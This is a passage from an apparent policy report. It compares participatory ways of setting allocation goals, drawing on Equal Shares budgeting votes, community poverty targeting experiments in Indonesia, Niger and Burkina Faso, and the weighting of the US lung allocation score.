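Papasotiropoulos and colleagues propose a compromise called bounded overspending, which lets supporters buy a project they can nearly afford. For the ten voters, it funds two majority projects and one minority project, at a total cost of 86. Many people would probably find that fairer than either of the other results, although the four minority voters now control only half of their 40.

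A different problem can arise when voters score projects: Equal Shares can choose a project that nearly everyone values much less than another. Suppose 99 voters give project A 100 points and project B 2 points, while one voter gives A 1 point and B 2. If either project would use the whole budget, everyone has to help pay for it. Equal Shares then picks B, because the method compares projects by their value to the least satisfied person who pays. Papasotiropoulos and colleagues saw this in some committee elections with scores, but it can't happen when voters only approve projects.

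### Equal Shares in real votes

The Polish city of Wieliczka used Equal Shares in April 2023 to divide 1 million złoty among environmental projects. Its 6,586 voters chose 30 of the 64 projects. *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023* (2023) compares this result with what the usual rule would have funded from the same ballots. Equal Shares left 18 percent of voters with none of the projects they had approved, while the usual rule would have left 28 percent with none and funded nothing in the southern part of the municipality.

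The people who made this comparison had helped develop the method, but they published a technical report that lets others check the count. More seriously, they had to raise the paper share from 151 to 313 złoty to use up the budget, so about half of the paper money was never spent. Voters whose projects won controlled much more of the spending than those whose projects lost. Half of the voters had approved only one project, so the method often had no second choice of theirs to fund.

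With Equal Shares, Wieliczka had a precise reason for each rejection. One environmental lesson project cost 50,000 złoty, and its supporters had 49,998 left. They could see that the more popular projects they had also approved had used up the rest of their money.

Aarau, in Switzerland, followed in June 2023 with a much smaller budget of 50,000 francs. Voters spread ten points over at least three projects. *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023) reports that about 1,800 of the 22,000 residents took part and that Equal Shares funded 17 projects, while the usual rule would have funded 7. Every district got something, whereas the usual rule would have funded only citywide projects and those in the central district, according to *Aarau Stadtidee 2023*. Świecie in Poland, Assen in the Netherlands and Winterthur in Switzerland have since used the method, according to *Fair Voting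 Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025).

Researchers have also recounted many older votes under different rules. In *Participatory Budgeting: Data, Tools, and Analysis*, Faliszewski, Flis and colleagues (2023) built a public library of these votes and found that Equal Shares would have produced considerably fairer results than the usual rule. In *A General Theory of Proportionality with Additive Utilities*, Skowron (2026) used more than 1,300 votes to compare the usual rule with several proportional ones, including a new version of bounded overspending.

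| Projects on the ballot | Voters with nothing: usual rule | Voters with nothing: bounded overspending |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 20.6% | 21% |
| 11 to 30 | 19.06% | 15.2% |
| More than 30 | 19.9% | 13.3% |

The gain depends on a long ballot. With ten or fewer projects, a proportional rule left about as many voters with nothing as the usual rule did. This is discouraging for votes on allocation goals, because a housing agency would probably offer only three or four options. Skowron also counted cases where a group that agreed on a project, and was large enough to deserve it, got too little. On long ballots, there were an average of 2.9 such cases per vote under the usual rule and almost none under bounded overspending.

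These gains leave majorities with less of what they want. In Skowron's tests, standard Equal Shares spent 16 to 18 percent less than the usual rule on projects that the average voter had approved. *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam* (2023) found in 35 votes that the method made the worst-served minority more satisfied and the majority less satisfied, and that it was harder to explain. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises* (2024) found in 811 votes that Equal Shares was likely to drop some of the four most popular projects.

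All of these comparisons apply different voting rules to the same ballots. But people might vote differently, and propose different projects, if they knew that cheap projects needed fewer votes. Aarau told both voters and proposers this in advance, so its ballots aren't a perfect guide to what would have happened under the usual rule.

### Receipts in Winterthur

Winterthur went further by letting participants set weights. Each year, a cultural foundation there invites residents chosen by lot to give out about 400,000 francs. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025) describes how the 2024 committee allocated half of the money by Equal Shares and half by discussion. Some members were unsure whether to back what they personally liked or judge on behalf of the city. The 38 members of the 2025 committee therefore did both, using a system presented in *Komitee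 Equal Shares* (Yang and Scheurer, 2025).

The members agreed on eight aims for the money. Each member then spread 15 points across them, and the totals became weights, from 19 percent for curiosity and learning down to 6 percent for tradition and history. The members also decided how much of the budget to allocate according to the aims. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent, with an average of 49.5 and a median of 50, so they settled on half.

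Small groups then gave points to projects that served each aim, and members cast their personal votes. The software treated each aim as an extra voter with its own money. The tradition and history aim had 6 percent of the aims' half of the budget, or about 11,400 francs, which was more than the average grant of 8,812. A project won when the members and aims supporting it could together cover its cost. A puppet theatre project costing 14,893 francs needed both its 37 points from individual members and its 26 points from the groups.

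Afterwards, each member and each aim got a voting receipt listing the projects their money had paid for and how much had gone to each. Members could use it to check the count and object to mistakes.

The committee funded 43 projects. The usual rule would have funded 35 using only the personal votes, or 33 using only the groups' points. Yang and Scheurer also scored each set of projects by how well it served the eight aims, and the committee's set scored 86, compared with 71 and 68.5 for the alternatives. But all three sets scored about 2 points per project, so the committee's set scored higher because it had more projects rather than better ones.

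Of the 32 members who answered a survey, 30 were satisfied or rather satisfied with their opportunities to take part. This is encouraging, although Scheurer works for the foundation and each member had received 500 francs for their time. Several said they hadn't understood the method. The organisers showed the results and receipts late on the decision day, which left little time to study them.

Some members also voted strategically. They saw the groups' results before casting their personal votes, and one removed every project that already had very high group support. Another ignored projects that seemed to have no chance. Yang and Scheurer suggest collecting both sets of votes before showing the results of either, at least where independent judgement matters.

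A household on the waiting list for a flat would need a different receipt, showing its scores, the weights, and how far it was from getting one. A list of what the participants' votes had funded wouldn't help the household much.

### One score for everyone

In Winterthur, there was still money for an aim with a weight of 6 percent. But a criterion with a weight of 0.06 in an allocation score doesn't reserve any flats, and will mostly just decide between households that are otherwise almost tied. This makes minority views much harder to protect when people choose weights than when they choose projects.

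Suppose ten participants are deciding how much weight to give need when allocating the city's 100 flats, with the remaining weight going to expected benefit. Six want 0.8 on need and four want 0.2. If the agency takes the median, the middle answer when all ten are put in order, the weight on need is 0.8. The six get exactly what they wanted and the four have no influence, much as under the usual rule for projects.

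The median gives people little reason to exaggerate. If someone who wants 0.2 says 0 instead, the median stays at 0.8. But a small change in who attends or what they want can move the median a lot. If two of the six people who want 0.8 changed their minds, or were replaced by two people who wanted 0.2, the median would fall to 0.2.

The median also works badly when there are several criteria. If three participants each put all their weight on a different criterion, the median for every criterion is zero. The agency would then need some other rule to produce weights that add up to one, and people might be able to manipulate that rule.

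Averaging gives everyone some influence. The average here is 0.56, which nobody chose. The earlier example had two applicants, A with more need and B with more expected benefit. The table adds a third, C, who falls between them on both measures.

| Weight on need | A (need 0.9, benefit 0.3) | B (need 0.5, benefit 0.8) | C (need 0.7, benefit 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, the majority's choice | **0.780** | 0.560 | 0.680 |
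| 0.56, the average | 0.636 | 0.632 | **0.656** |
| 0.2, the minority's choice | 0.420 | **0.740** | 0.620 |

The average gives the flat to C, which may be a good compromise, since both sides rank C second. But if the six think the most desperate households should come first, and the four want flats to go where they will help most, both groups may feel that the agency has ignored them.

Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If only A and B had applied, A would barely win with an average of 0.56. If one of the four said 0 instead of 0.2, A's average would fall to 0.54 and B would win. The six could respond by saying 1. If all ten exaggerated as much as possible, the average would be 0.6, which reflects only how many people were on each side. Anyone who still answered honestly would have less influence than those who exaggerated.

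In the Winterthur committee's vote on how much money should be allocated according to the aims, the average and median were almost the same, so it hardly mattered which one the organisers used. That is mildly reassuring, but the members were dividing money for culture. People whose homes depended on the result would have a much stronger reason to exaggerate.

### Splitting the places

The agency could split the flats instead of using a single weight, filling 60 with a weight of 0.8 on need and 40 with a weight of 0.2. This is close to what Equal Shares does with a budget, because each group's influence matches its size. Participants would also gain much less by exaggerating the weight they want, since their answers would no longer shift one weight applied to all the flats.

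Flats usually become available a few at a time, so the split needs to hold throughout the year. The agency could fill three of every five flats from the first list and two from the second. Skowron designed a more general method that produces a single ranking in which the top 10, the top 50 and any other cut-off are proportional. To use it, the agency could treat each participant as a voter who scores every household using her own weights, so nobody would have to vote on named families. But Skowron tested the method on participatory budgeting votes, and it might work less well for households.

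Splitting places also has drawbacks. C could come second on both lists and get nothing, while A and B are housed. And if only one flat is available, the agency must let the groups take turns or draw lots.

Participants could still vote strategically. Some households would be near the top of both lists, and each group would benefit from letting the other house them. The four could adjust their weights to avoid using their places on these households, much as some Winterthur members withheld points from projects that already had strong support.

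The agency would also have to explain why it was using two ideas of fairness. A household that narrowly missed getting a flat from the first list might reasonably object that someone with much less need got one from the second. The agency could say that participants disagreed, so it allocated a share of the flats according to each view, but that may sound like an excuse to someone still sleeping in a shelter.

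A proportional rule also gives a share to views that perhaps shouldn't have one. Funding an ugly sculpture because four of ten residents voted for it does little harm. But if four of ten participants want weights that put people with addictions last, a proportional split would let them apply those weights to 40 flats. If the agency used the median weights instead, the other six could stop them. An agency that splits the flats would therefore first need to set hard limits on what any group's score may do.

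## What changes when neighbours, and not a formula, decide who is poor?

When neighbours decide who is poor, they pick slightly fewer of the households that a spending survey would count as poor than a formula does. In Indonesia, people were still much happier with the neighbours' choices, which seem to have differed from the formula's mainly because neighbours had a different idea of poverty. In Niger, where far more money was at stake, people who were left off the list preferred a formula.

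Many poor people have no payslip, so aid programmes often have to choose between a formula and neighbours' judgement to decide who is poor. A proxy means test is a formula that predicts a household's poverty from its assets and other visible facts. In community-based targeting, local people decide which households should receive aid, usually at a meeting. For an allocation system, the choice raises the question of whether affected people should define need, measure it, or both.

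### Name cards on a string

The best-known comparison comes from Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012), in *Targeting the Poor*. They worked with the Indonesian government in 640 sub-villages, which are neighbourhoods averaging 54 households. An earlier national cash programme had caused so much anger over its lists that more than 2,000 village officials refused to take part. In the experiment, each selected household received about $3, once, which is a little more than a labourer's daily wage. The government fixed the number of recipients in each sub-village beforehand, and the researchers randomly assigned one of three ways to choose them:

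- **Formula.** Surveyors visited every household and recorded 49 indicators, such as the type of wall, whether the family had a motorbike, and the education of the household head. A formula for each district turned these into a prediction of consumption per person, and the households with the lowest scores got the money.
- **Community ranking.** A facilitator hung a string across a room, with one end for the poorest and the other for the best-off. He drew name cards in random order, asked residents which households were better off, and placed each card on the string until everyone had a rank.
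- **Hybrid.** Residents held the same meeting, but surveyors then applied the formula to the lowest-ranked households. They checked 1.5 times as many households as there were payments.

The researchers had already surveyed consumption in a sample of households. They counted an error whenever a household living on less than about $2 a day per person received no payment, or a household above that line received one.

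| | Formula | Community | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households misclassified | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Complaints in the comment box, per sub-village | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Sub-village heads who found the method appropriate | 57% | 94% | 76% |
| Match with surveyed consumption | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Match with neighbours' private rankings | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Match with households' views of their own poverty | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
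| Administrative cost per village | $146 | $65 | $166 |

The matches are rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

The meetings were slightly less accurate than the formula. In a typical sub-village, the formula would misclassify about 16 households and the meeting about 18, a difference significant only at the 10 percent level. Most of the extra mistakes involved households near the poverty line. The meetings identified the very poor at least as well as the formula did, but the formula itself missed 52 percent of poor households. When Alatas and colleagues simulated larger payments, the three methods reduced poverty by about the same amount.

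They also looked for elite capture. In half of the sub-villages that held meetings, the sub-village head chose who could attend, up to a limit of seven people. The error rate was no higher in those sub-villages. Local leaders and their relatives were about 7 percentage points less likely to be on the list under community ranking than under the formula.

People were just as satisfied after these small meetings as after the open ones, so taking part probably wasn't what pleased them, though Olken's village votes had suggested it was. Residents may have liked knowing that someone local had decided, or preferred the list itself. Some evidence supports the second explanation, since people in community-ranking areas wanted to add about a third fewer households to the list and remove about half as many.

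### A widow on $2.10 a day

Suppose two households are candidates for the last payment. One is a widow who lives on $2.10 a day, and the other is a couple who both have steady work and live on $1.90 each. Their neighbours choose the widow. The researchers' measure counts this as two errors, because the widow is above the poverty line and was paid, while the couple is below it and wasn't. But the neighbours may know that the couple spends less per person and still think the widow needs the money more.

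Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2010), in an earlier version of the paper, express this as two social welfare functions, which are rules for combining effects on different people into one measure:

government's total = sum of (household's weight × value of its consumption)

community's total = sum of (household's weight × value of its consumption and other circumstances)

Neighbours and a formula can differ in what they count, such as earning power or the number of dependants, and in how much weight they give each household. A consumption survey measures only how well either method meets the government's goal.

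The Indonesian rankings fit this account. Neighbours ranked widows about 10 percentile points poorer than other households with the same consumption. They also treated people with little schooling as poorer, and those with well-connected relatives as richer, presumably because such relatives could help in a crisis. Meetings held during the day drew more women but produced much the same results, so this idea of poverty seems to have been widely shared.

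If neighbours didn't know what a household consumed and guessed from widowhood and schooling, their rankings could show a similar pattern. Alatas and colleagues can't fully rule this out, but they have two good reasons to doubt that it explains most of the difference. Neighbours' rankings contained information about consumption that the formula's indicators missed. Households' views of their own poverty also matched their neighbours' rankings better than they matched consumption, although people presumably know roughly what they spend.

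Some of the errors were probably real mistakes. Meetings lasted 1.7 hours on average, and accuracy seemed to fall as they went on. The last household ranked was an estimated 5.6 percentage points more likely to be misclassified than the first, although this difference could be due to chance.

The choice of poverty measure also matters when no neighbours are involved. *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps* (2026) compares two ways to find the poorest areas, one based on assets and one on consumption. Only 17 of the 25 areas ranked poorest by consumption were also ranked poorest by assets. So a model could predict assets perfectly and still look inaccurate to someone who cares about consumption.

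### Why the hybrid disappointed everyone

The hybrid was meant to combine local knowledge with a check on local leaders. It was no more accurate than the community's ranking, and it left people much less satisfied. Alatas and colleagues conclude that there is no case for the hybrid, at least in this form, because its main advantage was protection against capture by local leaders, and there was no such capture.

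The order of the steps probably made things worse. If there were 16 payments, residents nominated 24 households and the formula chose among them. Each household therefore had to pass two tests based on different goals. Residents could leave out a family with low consumption because they didn't consider it poor, and the formula could reject a widow whom everyone considered poor. J-PAL's *Effectively Targeting Anti-Poverty Programs in Indonesia* suggests that residents were less satisfied because they influenced only the preliminary list.

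A housing agency could easily make the same mistake by asking homeless people for a shortlist and then ranking it with its own score. Alatas and colleagues suggest trying the reverse, which is to apply the formula first and then have residents add very poor households that it missed.

Combining methods can also do harm outside the programme. *Efficiency, Legitimacy and Impacts of Targeting Methods* (Premand and Schnitzer, 2018) cites a study by Cameron and Shah of another Indonesian programme that mixed the two methods. The study found that crime rose and social capital fell within communities.

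### When the payment is more than $3

A single payment of $3 gives leaders little reason to cheat. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2013), in *Does Elite Capture Matter?*, therefore ran a second experiment in 400 Indonesian villages with a programme that paid poor families about $150 a year for up to six years. In some villages, residents could change the formula's list at an open meeting, while in others local leaders could change it in private. Leaders and their relatives were still no more likely to be selected than other households with similar consumption.

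But the researchers found that in some of the government's other programmes, formal leaders, such as village heads, and their relatives were up to 8 percentage points more likely than comparable households to receive benefits. This favouritism occurred when officials handed out the benefits, not when they drew up the original lists. The welfare losses were small because leaders' families were few and only about 9 percent richer than others. Eliminating the favouritism would have improved the programmes' welfare gains by less than 1 percent, compared with 26 to 31 percent from applying the formula properly.

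The results from Niger are less favourable to selection by neighbours. Premand and Schnitzer studied a programme there that paid households about $20 a month for two years. They randomly assigned 318 villages to one of three methods for choosing recipients: a proxy means test, a formula for predicting food insecurity, or community selection. In the community selection villages, three five-person committees ranked households separately, and the programme averaged their rankings.

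In Niger, households chosen by the proxy means test consumed 15 percent less per person than those chosen by the committees. The methods did about equally well on most other measures, including assets, income and food security. The proxy means test also matched villagers' views of who was poor about as well as the committees did.

People were not more satisfied with community selection either. Among households that received nothing, those in villages with a proxy means test were 7 percent more likely to want the same method again than those in villages with committees, and those in villages with the food formula were 11 percent more likely. Almost half of the people surveyed thought committee members might try to benefit themselves, and they had reason to be suspicious. Members of the leaders' committee raised their own households' chance of selection by 14 points through favourable rankings,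 and members of the mixed committee raised theirs by 20 points. Averaging the three rankings cut the advantage to about 8 points.

The method of choosing recipients mattered much less to people than whether they got the money. Recipients rated their satisfaction at 3.7 out of 4 and non-recipients at 2.9. About 85 percent of households were poor and the programme could pay only 43 percent, so even a perfect list would have left out about half of the poor. An agency with 100 flats and 1,000 homeless households would have a much worse shortage, and it would have turned down most of the people judging its method.

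The two countries differ in too many ways to single out the larger payment as the cause. Niger's villages were poorer and more equal, which makes households harder to tell apart, and small committees made the decisions. But Niger is probably the better guide to how people behave when the result really matters to them.

### The old and the sick in Burkina Faso

Hillebrecht, Klonner and colleagues compared the two approaches in 36 villages and 22 neighbourhoods of a small town in Burkina Faso (*Community-Based versus Statistical Targeting of Anti-Poverty Programs*). Each community elected three residents, who ranked its households, and the poorest fifth got half-price health insurance. The researchers calculated which households a formula would have chosen but did not use it to select anyone, so the formula's results assume that nobody would have lied to the surveyors.

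When poverty was measured by consumption, residents of the town misclassified 23.8 percent of households, close to the formula's 22.9 percent and much better than the 35.4 percent expected from a random draw. In the villages, residents did barely better than chance.

When villagers ranked households, they gave a lot of weight to old age and illness. A household in which half the members were 55 or older was 17 percentage points more likely to be chosen than one with no older members. Choosing older and sicker households counted as an error because they tended to consume more. It is hard to call this a mistake when the benefit was cheaper health insurance, even though the organisers had asked for the poorest households.

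Hillebrecht and colleagues also found some evidence of ethnic favouritism, as minority households were less likely to be chosen. In Indonesia, by contrast, the meetings ranked ethnic minorities as slightly poorer than their consumption implied. A community's goal can therefore reflect compassion for widows in one place and prejudice in another, so a sponsor that respects local definitions of need still has to set limits on them.

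### What neighbours know, and what they don't

Neighbours can only judge the people they know. In Niger, the average household was known to 73 percent of the other households surveyed in its village. Each of the three committees was more likely to wrongly leave out a poor household that fewer people knew. Averaging their judgments removed this disadvantage, which is a good reason to ask several separate groups.

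Homeless people in a large city would know far fewer of the others on the waiting list. Someone sleeping in a car may know nobody on it. Ranking by name would favour people who live in the same shelter or have been homeless for a long time, even if everyone ranked honestly.

Neighbours do seem able to predict poverty to some extent, so some of their apparent errors may have been good forecasts. In *Dynamic Properties of Poverty Targeting*, Hillebrecht, Klonner and Pacere (2020) followed households in Burkina Faso after an earlier selection. The formula was better at finding households that were poor at the time, but residents' choices were more accurate a year later, and after 30 months the two were equally accurate. The published version, *The dynamics of poverty targeting*, is more cautious and reports only that the formula's advantage disappeared at both later dates. Even this weaker finding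 matters, because aid often arrives a year or more after selection.

Formulas also have large gaps. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) reports that, across nine African countries, a standard regression explained between 12 percent (Ethiopia) and 50 percent (Burkina Faso) of the variation in consumption. A machine-learning method did slightly better in four countries and slightly worse in five. A more sophisticated method won't help much if the facts surveyors can collect are only weakly related to how people live.

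Collecting those facts also costs money. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) uses a simulated Ethiopian cash programme to study the trade-off between gathering data on more households and paying more of them. In the Burkina Faso comparison, community selection cost $2,373 in total. The formula would have cost $83,713 if the programme had to collect all the data, but $5,761 if the data already existed. A housing agency that already keeps records on its applicants would save much less by asking neighbours.

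### Working out a programme's values from its choices

A community could also define need by giving examples and letting a model learn the goal from them. *AllotNet* (2026) presents a model of people's moral judgements about who should receive humanitarian aid. Its validation used a synthetic population, so the paper is weak evidence about how well this approach would capture real communities' views.

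The paper shows how hard it is to evaluate such a system. In data from Cox's Bazar in Bangladesh, one ranking missed 75 percent of the households that were poor by one measure of food insecurity and 49 percent of those poor by another. The second group was about five times as large, which makes a lower miss rate easier to achieve. But a sponsor could make the same ranking look bad or mediocre by choosing the measure.

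Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, work backwards from decisions that a programme has already made. They start with a randomised trial and use machine learning to estimate how much each household would gain. They then look for the values that would best explain the programme's ranking, using roughly this formula:

priority = household's weight × (gain in consumption + value of health × gain in health + value of schooling × gain in schooling + a fixed value for taking part)

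If a programme gives equal priority to a household that would gain 100 and one that would gain 80, it treats each unit of the second household's gain as worth 1.25 times as much as a unit of the first's.

One study used the way PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty programme, ranked households to infer how much weight it gave different groups. Indigenous households were more likely to get into the programme, but they also benefited so much more from it that the ranking was consistent with giving them 11.7 percent less weight than other households. Poorer, larger and less educated households got extra weight. These weights were similar to the preferences Mexican residents expressed in a 2021 survey about hypothetical allocations.

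This would be a useful check on an existing housing score, because affected people could compare the values it implies with their own. But the method has serious limits. It assumes that any outcome left out of the formula has no value, so whoever picks the outcomes still has a lot of influence. It also needs a trial that included people the programme would normally reject. And the values it finds are consistent with the ranking but may not be the ones the ranking's designers intended.

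### Letting people define need and a model measure it

The Indonesian data suggest that neighbours could define need and a formula could apply their definition. Neighbours' rankings depended on most of the formula's 49 indicators in sensible ways, so the government could have fitted the formula to those rankings instead of to consumption. None of these experiments tried this. In principle, a formula fitted this way would extend the community's definition of need to households that no neighbour knows, and it would treat the last household ranked the same as the first. It would also put the weights in writing, so a sponsor could find and remove a penalty for belonging to an ethnic minority.

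Homeless people choosing how to allocate flats could judge invented or anonymous cases, and the agency could build a score that follows their judgements. This is probably more realistic than asking them to rank each other by name. No committee member could then move her own household up the list directly, although she could still favour cases that resemble it.

The model would leave out some of what neighbours know. In Niger, the proxy means test was somewhat more likely than the committees to wrongly exclude households that had suffered several recent shocks, such as a drought or an illness. A housing score would have the same problem with someone whose situation got worse last week, so people would need a way to report what is missing from the records.

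It is unclear whether people would accept the results of a model trained on villagers' idea of poverty as readily as Indonesian villagers accepted their neighbours' list. The model might satisfy them too if the villagers were satisfied because the list matched their idea of poverty, but it may not if they mainly liked knowing that local people had decided. The hybrid shows how quickly approval can fall when a formula determines the final list.

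## What happened when patients and the public helped weight the US organ allocation score?

Patients and the public had some influence on the score used to allocate donated lungs in the US, although professionals outnumbered them in the exercise that collected people's values. The score came into use in March 2023, and fewer people seem to have died waiting since then. In November 2025, the transplant network's board decided to change the weights against the advice of its own lung committee and without asking the public first.

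The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for allocating organs from deceased donors in the United States. The federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) oversees it. Its lung score is probably the closest real case to affected people setting an AI system's allocation goal. The score ranks candidates nationwide and relies on statistical models, fitted to past patients' records, that predict how long a candidate would live with and without a transplant.

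### Ten years of argument over kidneys

The network had already spent a decade debating its kidney allocation formula in public. David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code* (2022) follows that debate from 2004 until a new system started in December 2014. Before then, waiting time mostly decided who got a kidney. Transplant experts proposed giving much more weight to how many extra years of life each patient could expect from a transplant. This would have produced more years of life in total but moved many kidneys from older patients to younger ones.

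Patients and others objected at public meetings and in written comments, and the network eventually dropped the idea. A later proposal to match donors and recipients by age raised concerns about age discrimination law. The final system used predicted survival only for the best fifth of kidneys, which went first to the fifth of adult candidates expected to live longest after a transplant. It also counted waiting time from the start of dialysis, even if a patient joined the list years later. This helped people whose doctors had referred them late, many of them Black.

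Public input, mostly objections to proposals that experts had written, helped limit the survival model's role in allocation. Experts' doubts about how well the model worked also contributed to the change. For lungs, though, the network asked people about their priorities before it wrote the formula.

### Comparing two things at a time

The network used the analytic hierarchy process, which turns people's pairwise comparisons of criteria into numerical weights. Suppose a participant compares three criteria: how urgently a candidate needs a transplant, how long she would survive afterwards, and how near she is to the donor. To the participant, urgency matters twice as much as survival and six times as much as nearness, and survival matters three times as much as nearness. Each row of the table compares one criterion with all three.

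| | Urgency | Survival | Nearness | Row average | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2.29 | 0.60 |
| Survival | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 1.14 | 0.30 |
| Nearness | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.10 |

The row average is a geometric mean. For urgency, it is the cube root of 12 (1 × 2 × 6). Each weight is a row average divided by the sum of the three row averages.

These answers are consistent, because two times three is six. People's real answers often contradict each other. If the participant had said that survival was five times as important as nearness, her three answers would be slightly inconsistent, and the method would give weights of 0.58, 0.34 and 0.08.

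Answering "which of these two matters more?" is much easier than dividing 100 points among many criteria, but the number of questions grows quickly with each added criterion. Six criteria, as in the lung exercise, need 15 comparisons, and eight need 28.

Combining people's answers can also hide disagreement. If one person says urgency is four times as important as survival and another says the reverse, the geometric mean of their answers is 1. That ratio treats the two criteria as equally important, which neither person believes.

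### From 81 percent to 10

The old lung rules sorted candidates into 36 classes, partly by distance and blood type, then ranked the candidates within each class. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) gives the example of a very sick candidate 251 nautical miles from the donor who could not move ahead of a healthier candidate with the same blood type at 249 nautical miles.

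Researchers worked backwards from these rules to estimate the weights they implied, much as others did with PROGRESA's ranking of Mexican households. For lungs from adult donors, closeness to the donor had 81 percent of the weight, medical priority 10 percent, blood type 5 percent and age 4 percent. Nobody seems to have chosen the 81 percent deliberately, and the network had never analyzed its rules this way.

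In the summer of 2020, the network invited the public, patients and professionals to do the comparison exercise online, but only 196 people submitted answers. OPTN (2020) reports that 44 percent of participants were transplant hospital professionals and 31 percent were patients, a category that included relatives and donors. About ten of the 57 patients (17 percent), or 5 percent of all participants, were waiting for a transplant or related to someone who was. Their chances depended most directly on the new score. Many of the patients lived around Washington, D.C., because a committee member there had encouraged them to participate.

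Network staff argued that informed participation mattered more than a large sample. That argument is reasonable if the aim is to find considerations experts have missed, but weak if the results are supposed to represent what patients want. The network's lung committee, mostly transplant specialists, did the exercise separately.

| | Old policy (estimated) | Committee's exercise | Community's exercise | Adopted score |
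|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placement efficiency | 81% | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| Priority by age, mainly for children | 4% | 26% | 22% | 20% |
| Urgency against survival after transplant | 67 to 33 | about 75 to 25 | 56 to 44 at most, about even in several groups | 50 to 50 |

Placement efficiency mostly means being near the donor hospital. Reducing its weight was by far the biggest change, but the committee and the community agreed on it almost exactly, so the specialists would presumably have made it without asking anyone else.

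The balance between urgency and survival is better evidence that the community exercise influenced the score. The committee's answers gave urgency three times as much weight as survival. Every group in the community exercise gave survival a larger share than the old policy did, and the final score weighted the two equally. Miller and Alcorn say the committee included equal weights in its first simulations to test this preference.

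The network had planned to measure survival for one year after a transplant. In comments alongside their answers, some participants said this was too short, and the committee switched to five years after an analysis found that the longer prediction was about as reliable. Participants therefore helped change the outcome that the score counts as well as its weight, which is more than most participatory budgeting votes let residents do.

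In the simulations, weighting urgency and survival equally led to more deaths on the waiting list. With efficiency at 10 percent, 260 patients died waiting, compared with 231 when urgency counted twice as much as survival. Equal weighting also lowered the share of recipients who died within two years of their transplant from 23.71 percent to 23.44 percent, or about 3 fewer deaths per 1,000 recipients. The two-year figure may miss later benefits, since the score counts survival over five years. Participants might have answered the survey differently if they had seen these numbers, but they compared the criteria in 2020, and the simulations with five-year survival were not ready until May 2021.

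### Who chose the final numbers

The exercise did not bind the lung committee, which chose the weights to propose, or the network's board of directors, which had the final say. The committee also used ten simulated scenarios in two rounds, a machine-learning analysis by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a further public comment period in 2021. Federal rules require the network to consider medical urgency, avoid futile transplants, address children's needs and place organs efficiently, so neither the committee nor the participants could have chosen to ignore any of these entirely.

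The resulting composite allocation score has a maximum of 100 points:

- 25 for waiting-list survival, with more points for candidates likely to die soon
- 25 for expected survival after a transplant
- 15 for biology, split equally between blood type, antibodies that make matching difficult, and height
- 25 for patient access, of which 20 go to candidates under 18 and 5 to people who have previously donated an organ
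- 10 for placement efficiency

Each candidate gets a rating from 0 to 100 on every criterion. Urgency has a weight of 25 percent, so an urgency rating of 75.608 adds 18.902 points to the candidate's score.

The committee also chose the scales that produce those ratings, which matter as much as the weights. The scale for survival after a transplant values every extra day equally, while the scale for urgency is curved, so losing a day counts for much more when a candidate has only a few left. The committee reasoned that someone who can wait four days loses a quarter of her remaining chance each day, while someone who can wait 100 days loses 1 percent. The argument is sensible, but it is also a value judgement that the comparison exercise did not cover.

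The network's public online tool let people adjust the weights or scales and see how sample rankings changed.

### What happened after March 2023

The early results are good. The review *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* finds that more candidates got transplants and fewer died waiting, with no loss in short-term survival. Access also seems to have improved for women, short candidates and some people whose antibodies make it hard to find a matching donor. Short people, many of them women, have trouble getting lungs that fit.

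The size of the fall in deaths is less certain. MedPath's *New Lung Allocation System Reduces Waitlist Deaths by 75% Since 2023 Implementation* describes a Columbia University study of 24,368 patients listed since February 2015. The study includes years before November 2017, when the network first widened the area for sharing lungs, so some of the 75 percent fall may be due to that earlier change or to better care. The network's simulations predicted a fall of about 40 percent, from 435 deaths to 260.

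It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from asking the public. Simulated deaths fell to 280 even with 20 percent of the weight on efficiency, so most of the predicted benefit came from dropping the old distance boundaries, which the specialists already wanted. The exercise may have made the change easier to defend, but nobody seems to have measured that.

Candidates with blood type O did badly at first. They can generally receive lungs only from type O donors, while type O lungs can go to people of any blood type. The old rules partly protected them by putting candidates with the donor's exact blood type ahead of those with a compatible type. The new score replaced that protection with points for blood type.

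Transplants for type O candidates then fell unexpectedly. In a comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, Neeraj Sinha, who works at a member institution of the network, says the simulations had underestimated the effect of removing the old priority. He says a correction in September 2023 raised type O candidates' points to 5, the full amount available for blood type. Their transplant rate improved, but not enough to solve the problem. In October 2025, the lung committee was still looking for ways to get them transplants sooner (OPTN, 2025).

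The scale for blood type gave type O candidates too few of the available points, an error the simulation failed to reveal. Correcting it did not require a new weight for blood type, which was already 5 percent. People choosing between criteria in an online survey could hardly have caught this mistake, but they could have insisted in advance on quick monitoring of each group's transplant rate and a right to reopen the score. The network found and corrected the error within about six months, which is fast compared with the ten-year kidney debate.

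Sinha also points out that the score can't change when a local doctor refers someone or which patients a hospital agrees to list.

### The kidney exercise

The network repeated the comparison exercise for kidneys in early 2022, as a first step toward a similar score. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) reports 431 participants, more than twice as many as for lungs. But 65 percent of them were transplant hospital professionals. Only 10 percent were patients (about 43 people), and 1 percent were members of the general public and others (about four people). City participatory budgeting has often done better at attracting the people it is meant to serve.

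In the average of the groups' rankings, medical urgency came first and placement efficiency last. The network also calculated a version of the overall weights that counted each of six groups equally, to stop hospital professionals from dominating them.

| | Share of participants | Share when groups count equally |
|---|---|---|
| Four professional groups | 90% | 67% |
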